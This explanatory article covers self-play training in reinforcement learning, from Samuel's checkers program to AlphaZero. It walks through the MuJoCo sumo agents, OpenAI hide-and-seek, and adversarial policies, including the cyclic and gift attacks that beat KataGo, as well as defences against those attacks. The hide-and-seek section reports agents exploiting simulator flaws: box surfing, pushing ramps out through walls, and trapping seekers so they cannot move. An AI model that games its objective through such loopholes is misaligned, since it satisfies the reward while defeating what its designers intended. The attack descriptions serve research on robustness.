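# Self-play against copies and the diversity of training partners in machine learning

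## How self-play works and what can vary in a training partner

In self-play, a machine learning agent improves at a game by playing against or alongside copies of itself. It needs only the rules and a way to score the outcome, not human opponents or records of human games, and its opponents improve at the same pace as it does. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, lists Go, chess, poker and several video games among those in which self-play has surpassed human expertise. The lack of outside players and data is also a weakness, because apart from the rules, the agent encounters only behaviour that its own learning produced.

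Self-play builds on reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns from the results of its actions. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the visible part of a board, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, and is now usually a neural network that gives a probability to each available action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. In policy gradient methods, a common family, the agent plays many games, and the training algorithm estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. It then adjusts the network's weights to make the better actions more probable.

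### The training loop

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players spread armies over a grid, each seeing only their own territory and the cells next to it. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for it with self-play in its plainest form:

1. One neural network, with random weights at the start, fills both seats. Each seat feeds it only that side's view of the board, so the two copies can act differently in the same game.
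2. The copies play a large batch of games. The winner receives +1 and the loser −1, and nothing else earns a reward. A game still undecided after 2,048 turns counts as zero for both.
3. The moves of both sides go into one set of training data, and a policy-gradient update changes the weights.
4. The new weights go into both seats and the cycle starts again, so the opponent has changed exactly as much as the learner.

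Self-play needs help at the start, because two random networks on a full-sized map almost never find each other's base, and without wins they have nothing to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore began training with the bases two to six cells apart and widened the gap in stages. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent played on the public ladder for two months. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 189 games to 67 against the player the community regards as the best ever.

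Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual explanation for why a method built for a single learner should work with two: each player can treat the other as part of the environment. However, this environment changes with every update. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) avoids this problem by drawing a fixed past version of the policy as the opponent for each game, which makes that game an ordinary single-agent problem.

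Holding one copy's weights fixed is a remedy nearly as old as self-play. In 1959 Arthur Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program for an IBM 704 that scored positions with a weighted sum of board features and adjusted the weights as it played. Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, credit Samuel with the plain form, in which both sides share one scoring function and update it together. But Samuel reported that attempts to learn while playing both sides were "relatively unsuccessful", so he split the program in two. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha lost, it received a black mark, and after three of those the program set Alpha's leading weight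 to zero to get it unstuck.

In the first 28 games Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and the program came to play almost as well as a better-than-average player, though it learned erratically. Samuel then made several changes, including requiring Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied it. Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel warned against comparing the two series too closely, partly because a programming error had switched off the copying for part of the second series.

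### How alike the players are

Beta was an early *checkpoint*, a saved version of a policy from earlier in training. Checkpoints share the learner's history but keep habits that the learner has since dropped. Anyone who trains with them has to decide which versions to save and how often to play each. Hernandez and colleagues report that OpenAI Five, a team of agents for the video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past selves. They also point out that if opponents are drawn uniformly from a growing list of checkpoints, the learner plays the earliest, least skilled versions most often over the whole run, because those have been on the list longest.

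Separate training runs of one algorithm can differ more than checkpoints do. Even with the same code and rules, a different random start may determine which of several equally good habits an agent learns. Designers can also make partners different on purpose, by giving them other rewards or by training them to beat one fixed agent. A policy trained to beat one fixed agent is called an *adversarial policy*, and it is often weak against everyone else. A *population* is a set of different policies that serve as opponents or partners in training. People differ most from the learner, since nothing in its training produced their habits. Training with people is slow and expensive, so developers more often use records of human play.

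More varied opponents do not always improve training. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compares training opponents in a card game usually played by four people. An agent that trained against its current self won 90.1% of games in the easiest of three tests and 43.5% in the hardest. An agent that trained against checkpoints, which are saved earlier versions of itself, won 88.7% and 40.6%. With a second learning algorithm, training against checkpoints worked less well than even training against a single fixed, rule-based opponent. The paper's explanation is that current copies are opponents of just the right strength, while older versions make the training less effective. However, the training runs were short, and the paper leaves open whether checkpoints would help in longer ones.

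Straka and colleagues deployed their Generals.io agent with the network's weights averaged over roughly the last thousand updates. From the 4,000th update on, the averaged weights beat the newest weights in every test, by 65 rating points on average, equivalent to winning about 59% of games. They guess that the average retains responses to opponents that the latest version no longer meets.

### Games and measures

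How much a player can learn from a copy of itself depends on how far the players' interests conflict. In a *zero-sum game*, such as checkers, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a *cooperative game*, all players receive the same reward, as when two people carrying a sofa upstairs either both succeed or both fail. In a *mixed-motive game*, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In Zhang and colleagues' version, two prisoners serve two years each if both lie and seven each if both confess, but if only one confesses, that one serves one year and the other eight.

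A *best response* is the policy that scores highest against a given set of other players. For example, the best response to someone who always plays rock is to play paper. An *equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. In rock-paper-scissors, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose each move a third of the time. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, confessing shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium both confess and serve seven years, when they could have served two if both had stayed silent.

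*Exploitability* measures how much a policy loses to an opponent trained to beat it. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the average winnings of the strongest possible opponent, who plays half the games in each seat. In rock-paper-scissors, with a point for each win, always playing rock has an exploitability of one, and playing the three moves with equal probability has an exploitability of zero.

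*Cross-play* pairs agents from separate training runs. Suppose one run produces a driver that keeps left and another produces one that keeps right. Each does perfectly among its own copies, but they crash when paired with each other. Keeping left is a *convention*, an arbitrary but shared way of coordinating.

### Why copies can be enough

In one class of games a policy tested only against itself can be safe against everyone. Take a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, meaning that both seats offer the same options and payoffs. Write u(p, q) for the average payoff to policy p when it plays policy q. In the notation of Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, such a game is a function that changes sign when the players swap places:

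u(p, q) = −u(q, p).

Now suppose that no policy beats p when played against p, so that u(q, p) ≤ 0 for every q. Swapping the players gives

u(p, q) = −u(q, p) ≥ 0 for every q.

So p does not lose on average to any opponent, including those that never appeared in training. Since p also breaks even with itself, it is a best response to its own copy, and two copies of p form an equilibrium. Many games favour one seat, such as White in chess, but assigning the seats at random restores the symmetry, as Hernandez and colleagues do for Connect Four.

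The guarantee sets a modest minimum. In rock-paper-scissors, the even mixture only draws on average against a player who always plays rock, while paper would win every time. Rudolph and colleagues observe that in complex games, policies with low exploitability still tend to win reliably. Setting q = p in the equation gives u(p, p) = 0 for every policy, good or bad, so measuring a policy's progress requires an opponent other than its current copy.

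### Where the guarantee stops

The condition in the proof covers every possible policy, but a training run tries only the changes its algorithm can find, in the positions its copies happen to reach, so it finds an approximate best response at most. The result is also hard to check, because computing an exact best response requires going through the entire tree of possible games. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) instead uses search and reinforcement learning to train an opponent to beat one fixed agent. This method learned to exploit an agent built with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play system for chess and Go. A large network trained for a finite time may not reach an equilibrium even in such games, although Murphy's overview notes a proof that self-play converges to one in zero-sum games where nothing is hidden.

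Where players move simultaneously or hold hidden information, training may also cycle, with each new version beating the last but losing to an older one. To test how much this matters in practice, Rudolph and colleagues compared three ordinary policy-gradient methods in self-play with four more elaborate algorithms, including ones that train against averages or mixtures of past policies. Over 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information, none of the elaborate algorithms outperformed the ordinary methods on exploitability. They suggest that bad tuning may partly explain plain self-play's poor reputation, in particular too small a bonus for keeping the choice of moves random. Four of the five games resemble one another and the runs were short, so the result does not show that training against populations is unnecessary, but it does show that a theoretical risk of cycling is a poor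 predictor of which method will perform best.

Better training cannot close the other gap. Most games outside the two-player zero-sum class have several equilibria, and players following different equilibria can do badly together. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) illustrates the loss of the guarantee with a simple coordination game. In one such game, two players each choose A or B and score a point only if they match. A training run that settles on A has found a best response to its copy, and so has a run that settles on B, but an agent from the first run scores nothing when paired with an agent from the second.

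In a symmetric cooperative game both players receive the same reward, so u(p, q) = u(q, p), with no change of sign. If p is a best response to its own copy, then u(q, p) ≤ u(p, p), and so u(p, q) ≤ u(p, p). This means p can do no better with a stranger than with its copy, and may do far worse, whereas in the zero-sum game the same condition guaranteed p a minimum payoff against strangers. Agents for the cooperative games Hanabi and Overcooked have this problem when their private conventions fail with new partners. The zero-sum guarantee can also fail once there is a third player, even if the payoffs still sum to zero, although the 2023 paper proves that a version of it holds in multiplayer games that come close to splitting into suitable two-player contests.

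### Three comparisons

The effect of training with copies is best seen by comparing it with the alternatives. The simplest comparison keeps the rules and the reward fixed and changes only whether the other players are copies or a varied population. Exploitability is the natural measure when the players are rivals, and cross-play is the natural measure when they are partners.

Training on human data differs from training against copies because people often do not play the equilibrium that copies find. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) gives the example of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. In theory, accepting any positive offer is optimal, but fairness and pride also influence human players. An agent trained only against copies of itself cannot learn this. One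 remedy is to pull self-play training towards a *human anchor*, a policy fitted to records of human play.

*Social feedback* means signals from people or other agents about behaviour, such as approval, correction or votes. Training against copies differs from training on social feedback in the source of the reward as well as in the training partners. In board-game self-play, the rules alone determine the reward, so a win counts in full whatever the method, whereas a person giving feedback can score a win lower if they dislike the method. This difference matters for the agent's *objective*, which is what it pursues after training, as distinct from the reward that trained it. Two agents with the same record of wins against their copies may have different objectives, and more games against those copies may never reveal the difference.

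## Sumo and hide-and-seek: skills learned from competition

An agent that practises alone on a fixed task stops learning once it has solved the task, whereas an opponent that is also learning keeps changing the task. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a solitaire game in which the player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player adds a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

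Leibo and colleagues call the resulting series of tasks an *autocurriculum*. In an ordinary machine learning curriculum, a researcher arranges the tasks to make learning easier, whereas in an autocurriculum the tasks arise from the competition itself. When one player changes strategy, the other player's best response changes too, so a policy that used to win may start to lose. Training then moves that player to a new policy, which gives the first player a new problem. Both players reach unfamiliar situations by trying to win, without any bonus for exploring. A copy suits this process because it is about as strong as the learner. A beginner that plays an expert loses whatever it tries, so it learns little about which of its actions were better.

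If players forget how to beat old strategies, training can cycle as in rock-paper-scissors, so the tasks do not always get harder. Leibo and colleagues note that successful self-play systems therefore generally train against many older versions of the player as well as the latest one.

### Wrestlers and goalkeepers

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, tested whether competition could teach physical skills. They used a physics simulator called MuJoCo and two bodies, a four-legged "ant" with eight powered joints and a humanoid with 17. Pairs of agents played four games:

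- **Run to Goal:** the players start face to face, and each tries to be first to the goal on the far side.
- **You Shall Not Pass:** a runner tries to get past a blocker.
- **Sumo:** each player tries to knock the other down or push it out of a ring.
- **Kick and Defend:** a kicker and a goalkeeper play a penalty shootout.

The winner usually received +1000 and the loser −1000, but both players received −1000 for a draw in Sumo, so the game was not quite zero-sum. A blocker that stopped the runner received +1000 only if it was still standing at the end, and otherwise received 0. Successful goalkeepers received extra reward for touching the ball and for staying on their feet, which made their play look more realistic.

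An untrained humanoid that moves its joints at random almost never scores a goal, so early in training the agents also earned rewards for basics such as standing and moving forward. The reward at step t was

r(t) = α·s(t) + (1 − α)·R(t),

where s(t) is the reward for basic movement and R(t) is the result of the match, which is zero until the last step. The weight α fell steadily to zero over roughly the first 10–15% of training, and from then on only the result counted.

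Humanoid blockers learned to raise a hand to stop the runner, and runners learned to duck. Sumo wrestlers learned to hold a stable stance and knock opponents over with their heads. In another run, one wrestler charged and the other stepped aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right near the ball to fool the goalkeeper. The reward had no term for any of these behaviours. To check that the early movement reward was not responsible, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents with it switched on throughout. These agents lost clearly to the first group. Their wrestlers just stood and moved towards the centre of the ring, and their kickers carried the ball to the goal instead of kicking it.

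Later experiments give mixed evidence on how much the early reward matters. *KlaskTron* (2026), which trains agents for a tabletop ball game, found that rewarding only goals produced passive play. But adding a temporary reward for moving the ball towards the goal raised the agents' rating only from about 1240 to 1283, equivalent to winning about 56% of games. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio rewarded racing drones for winning, and the drones learned to overtake and block. They outperformed drones that had trained alone with a reward for progress along the course, especially on courses with obstacles, and their skills transferred more reliably from simulation to real drones.

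Bansal and colleagues also tested whether sumo skills were useful without an opponent. They set a wrestler's observations of its opponent to zero and pushed it with simulated gusts of wind. With the weakest gusts, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, while a humanoid trained alone to walk lasted 179. With the strongest gusts, the wrestler lasted 123 steps and the walker 95. OpenAI's blog post on the work, *Competitive Self Play*, said that walkers would fall over "immediately", which overstates the difference. The test also favors the wrestler, because sumo largely trains it to keep its balance when pushed. *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (2026), in which simulated robots learn to play tag, states more generally that self-play rewards only skills that help to win, so climbing stairs or carrying loads still needs a separate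 reward or examples to imitate.

### Older opponents and several opponents

When both players trained only against each other's newest version, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues therefore drew opponents at random from past versions and compared four ways of doing so in Sumo. They matched the four agents against one another at many points in training. The table shows each agent's average win rate, and draws account for part of the remainder.

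| Training opponents drawn from | Humanoid wins | Ant wins |
|---|---|---|
| The latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| The latest fifth of versions | 40% | 36% |
| The latest half of versions | 63% | 36% |
| All versions | 35% | 50% |

Training against only the latest version worked worst for both bodies, unlike in the card game Big 2, where current copies were the better opponents. How far back to go when choosing past versions as opponents depended on the body. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a humanoid from the start of training cannot stand, so beating it teaches nothing, whereas an ant that moves at random in a small ring is still a reasonable opponent.

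Agents that trained for very long specialized against their own opponent, even when they also faced older versions, and did worse against agents from other runs. The remedy was to train three policies together, each playing against all three and their past versions. In humanoid Sumo, the best of these three clearly beat the best of three agents that had each trained only with their own copies. Training together made little difference for ants, perhaps because ants from different runs behave much alike.

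### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an area with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game the seekers could not move and nobody earned anything. Agents could drag objects and lock them in place, but no reward depended on doing so. One network controlled every player on both teams. It went through six stages:

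1. Seekers chased, and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked them.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to jump into the shelters.
4. Ten million games later, hiders took the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there before building.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter.
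6. Hiders locked all the boxes before building.

The team had expected stage four to be the last. Riding a box ("box surfing") works because the simulator lets agents move themselves even while off the ground, and a box they are holding moves with them. Quanta Magazine reported that the researchers had not anticipated box surfing.

The agents exploited other flaws too. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way* that the first version of the game had no outer boundary, so hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. After the researchers enclosed the area, hiders found an angle that let them push a ramp through the outer wall and out of the game. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around it, but the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers could not move, and walled them in with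 boxes. Competition rewards exploiting a loophole as much as learning a skill, and the exploit stops working only if the other side finds a counter. The 2026 tag players also often move strangely, and the researchers have not yet worked out which of these movements exploit the simulator and which are poor play.

Varied surroundings also mattered, because playing against copies created new problems only when the surroundings allowed them. With randomly placed walls, all six stages appeared even with one player per team and a fixed set of boxes. Without walls, the same set-up produced only two stages, and hiders carried boxes around as shields.

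Baker and colleagues then retrained the agents on five other tasks and compared them with networks trained from scratch and with agents previously trained with a bonus for reaching rarely visited states. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both at locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked spots. They did slightly worse than the agents trained with the bonus at keeping count of boxes that had gone out of sight. They learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than a network trained from scratch, even though they had built shelters over hundreds of millions of games.

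On the two building tasks, agents from stage one, which had not yet used any tools, did about as well as agents from later stages. OpenAI wrote in a post about the work that the agents could move objects precisely in hide-and-seek but could not use this skill in other contexts with only a little retraining. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills are so entangled with the rest of the network's behaviour that they are hard to reuse in retraining.

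Agents can now learn the same strategies from far fewer games. *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao et al., 2026) had agents built on a pretrained model play hide-and-seek from camera images. After each round, the agents wrote notes for the next round's agents to read. They built shelters by round 4 and used ramps by round 10, compared with 25 million and 100 million games in the original experiment. The comparison is uneven because pretraining already teaches a model roughly what ramps are for. But it suggests that the original agents used most of those millions of games to learn things that human data could have taught them.

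### Opponents that win by lying down

Bansal and colleagues compared their agents with one another but, as *DiffFP* (2025) points out, did not study exploitability. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues studied the exploitability of the agents Bansal's team had released in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). They kept one agent, the victim, fixed and trained a new opponent from scratch, rewarding it only for winning. The opponent could play the victim an unlimited number of times but could not inspect its network. It trained for 20 million steps, under 3% of the victims' 680 million or more.

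The resulting blocker in You Shall Not Pass lay on the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal one. In humanoid Sumo, where falling means losing, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less than ordinary opponents did. It did much worse against ants, which Gleave and colleagues attribute to ants having fewer joint positions with which to influence what their opponents observe.

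Odd behaviour alone was not enough to win in Sumo or You Shall Not Pass, where opponents that went limp or moved at random won less than 1% of games. As goalkeepers in Kick and Defend, such opponents won as many as 30% to 50%. Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's real position from the runner by always showing it a typical starting position. This runner won 99% of games against the adversary but lost more often to the normal blocker, whose share of wins rose from 47% to 78%. The adversary had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it.

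The original rewards may have contributed. A blocker that had fallen earned nothing for stopping the runner, so the runner's training partners had a reason to stay on their feet, and the runner probably met few that lay down on purpose. By contrast, Gleave and colleagues counted every stopped runner as a win for the blocker, even if the blocker had fallen. In any case, the runner and its training partner had not reached an equilibrium, despite hundreds of millions of steps of practice.

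Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's wins from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Training against both worked better, although the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners, and the new adversaries won at least as often as the first had. The new adversaries lay down where the runner would trip over them, so retraining had at least made the runner harder to confuse. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) recounts that researchers later used adversarial policies to beat superhuman Go programs too.

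### Training the victim against a population

Practice against many adversaries might fix more weaknesses than practice against one. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested this idea in two much simpler zero-sum games. A main agent trained against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. The opponents then trained against the main agent, and the two phases alternated. Afterwards, a new adversary from outside the population attacked the finished agent.

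In Laser Tag, two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam. An adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform an agent that had trained for 25 million steps against copies of itself. It needed almost twice as long when the agent had trained against 80 opponents, and populations of 20, 40 and 60 gave smaller gains. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat these agents, whereas attacks on the self-play agents became less successful on average after 20 million steps. Self-play agents varied widely, and some resisted attack without any special training.

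In Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other has to work it out by watching the first. Training against two opponents was enough, and using 4, 8 or 16 gave no further benefit. An adversary had to train for at least as long as the main agent had before it could outperform that agent. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many distinct strategies a game allows, and Simple Push allows only a few. Defending was also easy in this game, as the original attack had failed until Czempin and Gleave added a channel through which players could send each other meaningless signals.

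Protecting an agent by training it against a population of n opponents takes n + 1 times as much computation as self-play, because each opponent trains for as long as the main agent. The largest population in Laser Tag took 81 times as much. Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra computation may be worthwhile where a defender can limit how often an attacker plays against the agent. Later work has not removed the weakness. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers games with more than two parties, reports that existing defences, including retraining against adversaries, still fail when attackers train again.

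## Go: superhuman strength with a lasting weakness

The simulated runners and wrestlers that lost to adversarial policies were clumsy by human standards, so lack of skill might explain their weaknesses. Go allows a better test, because self-play has produced Go programs far stronger than any person. Go is also the kind of game in which self-play has its best guarantee, because its two players have opposed interests and both see the whole board.

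In Go, the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour connected along the grid lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group removes the whole group from the board. A surrounded group can survive if it encloses two separate empty points, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Much of the skill in Go is judging, many moves ahead, which groups will survive.

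### How AlphaZero learns from its own search

DeepMind's first AlphaGo learned from human games before it began self-play, and beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games. It won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee and 89–11 against the stronger AlphaGo Master. AlphaZero then applied almost the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go.

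Both programs use a neural network with two outputs: a probability for each possible move, and an estimate of who will win. Training repeats a cycle:

1. The network plays both sides of a game. Before each move, the program searches ahead, which usually yields a better choice than the network's first guess.
2. When the game ends, the program stores each position with the search's preferences among the moves and the final result.
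3. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's preferences, and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual result.
4. The updated network plays the next games. Its better guesses make the next searches stronger, so the network can improve again by imitating them.

The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass, called a *visit*, follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in it. The network evaluates the new position, and this evaluation counts towards the average for every move on the path. At each step, the search follows the move *a* with the highest value of

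Q(a) + c·P(a)·√N / (1 + N(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average evaluation after move *a* so far, and P(a) is the probability that the network gives to the move. N is the number of visits to the current position, N(a) is the number that continued with *a*, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network considers likely but the search has rarely tried. At the end, the share of visits that went to each move, π(a), serves as the improved choice. For each stored position, training then reduces

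(z − v)² − Σ π(a)·log P(a),

where z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's estimate of z. AlphaGo Zero's version also has a small penalty on large weights.

*Learning to Play* (2026) credits the search with stabilizing self-play by improving the quality and diversity of the positions the network learns from. Small training steps also help, but they slow training and require many games.

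KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, follows the same cycle. Its network also predicts other things, such as which player will own each point at the end of the game, and this speeds up learning. By 2022 it was the strongest Go program available to the public, and many professionals used it to analyse their games.

### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for weaknesses in KataGo by keeping its weights fixed and training an adversary against it. The adversary had no special moves. Its training algorithm could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the weights. They used KataGo's own training method with three changes.

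First, the adversary learned only from its own moves, because its task was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. Second, its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas in ordinary self-play the search assumes both sides play alike. Third, the adversary began against early checkpoints of KataGo that did not search, because a network with random weights almost always loses to a strong program. When it won often enough, it moved on to later checkpoints and then to opponents that searched more.

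The first adversary exploited the rules of computer Go by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while stray stones still cancelled much of KataGo's territory. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

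They repeated the training against this patched version, and the new adversary found a weakness in how KataGo evaluates the board. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the attack. The adversary builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones, called the *cyclic group*. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until the ring is lost.

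KataGo badly misjudges these positions. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on two boards that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The activity differed mainly in a few channels of one layer, and later training against the attack changed the same channels.

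The cyclic adversary made 600 visits per move. It won all 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo playing without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. More search helped KataGo only slowly. In sets of 50 games, the adversary won 82% when KataGo made a million visits per move and 72% when it made ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary used about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

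The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle as in rock-paper-scissors. Earlier researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer in real games as players improve, which would make self-play safer at high levels of skill, but this cycle includes KataGo, which plays far above the human level.

People can learn the attack too. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match in July 2026. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*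 (2026), the deciding game was mainly a contest over territory, without fierce fighting in the middle. The matches involved different versions of KataGo, but they suggest that knowing the weakness helps an attacker much more than playing well does.

KataGo was not the only program with this weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Human players used the attack successfully against both, and against FineArt and Sai. This suggests that the weakness has a shared cause.

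### Three attempts to remove the weakness

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new attackers against each defended program. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the computing power used to train the attacker, including any older adversary it started from, as a share of that used to train the defender.

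| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
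| Ninth-round defender | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth-round defender | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Ninth-round defender | Separately trained | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

**Practice from chosen positions.** In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues call this *positional adversarial training*. In these games, KataGo still played against copies of itself. It learned to beat the original adversary, but then lost to retrained versions of that adversary.

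KataGo also lost to a new attack that does not involve a ring. In this *gift attack*, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, a move that makes sense only if KataGo can then take one back. But the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

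In February 2024 the developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero in 200 games, and the cyclic attacker's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which formed a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits. They started from an existing adversary and trained it for another 293 GPU-days, compared with about 41,500 for KataGo itself.

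The second defence, *iterated adversarial training*, ran for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. A new attacker then trained against the improved defender. With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat the attacker it had practised against and all earlier ones.

KataGo remained vulnerable to the next attacker. The ninth attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Another attacker, which had never played the earlier defenders, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Nearly all the attackers made rings, which differed in the size and position of the stones inside. These differences hardly matter to a human player, because capturing the inside group is the right answer to almost all of these rings. The defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. With equal search, the version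 it started from beat the ninth defender in 66% of games.

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a defender might eventually be able to practise against enough attacks if finding them took less computing power. The nine rounds did not come close to providing enough.

KataGo and the other programs all used convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points and pass it outwards layer by layer. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is alive, and that this test would fail on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it should not have the same weakness if convolution is the cause.

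Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch using only self-play. At 32,768 visits per move it reached about the level of top human players, or "just shy of superhuman" in the words of *Adversarial policies in Go*, and it won two of three games against professionals. It still lost 78% of games to a cyclic attacker at 65,536 visits. That attacker took more compute to train than the transformer, which used 563 GPU-days. The original adversary had already used 2,223 GPU-days, and adapting it took about 409 more. But even without adaptation, the original adversary won 2.5% of games when the transformer made 512 visits per move, although it loses to amateurs and had never played a transformer.

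So convolution is not necessary for the weakness, although a much deeper transformer might still avoid it. KataGo's project page announced the first official release with transformer networks in July 2026 and said in late August that self-play would soon switch to them. The new networks are stronger and more efficient, but there appears to be no published test of whether cyclic attacks still beat them.

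### Is self-play the cause?

With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining candidate. They suggest that playing an opponent with the same strength and reasoning discourages exploration. This could happen through the search formula, because the same network supplies P(a) and the evaluations for both sides. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, the copy that owns the ring does not defend it, and the other copy evaluates attacks on it poorly. The search then rarely visits the attacking moves, so the ring survives and the result seems to confirm the mistake.

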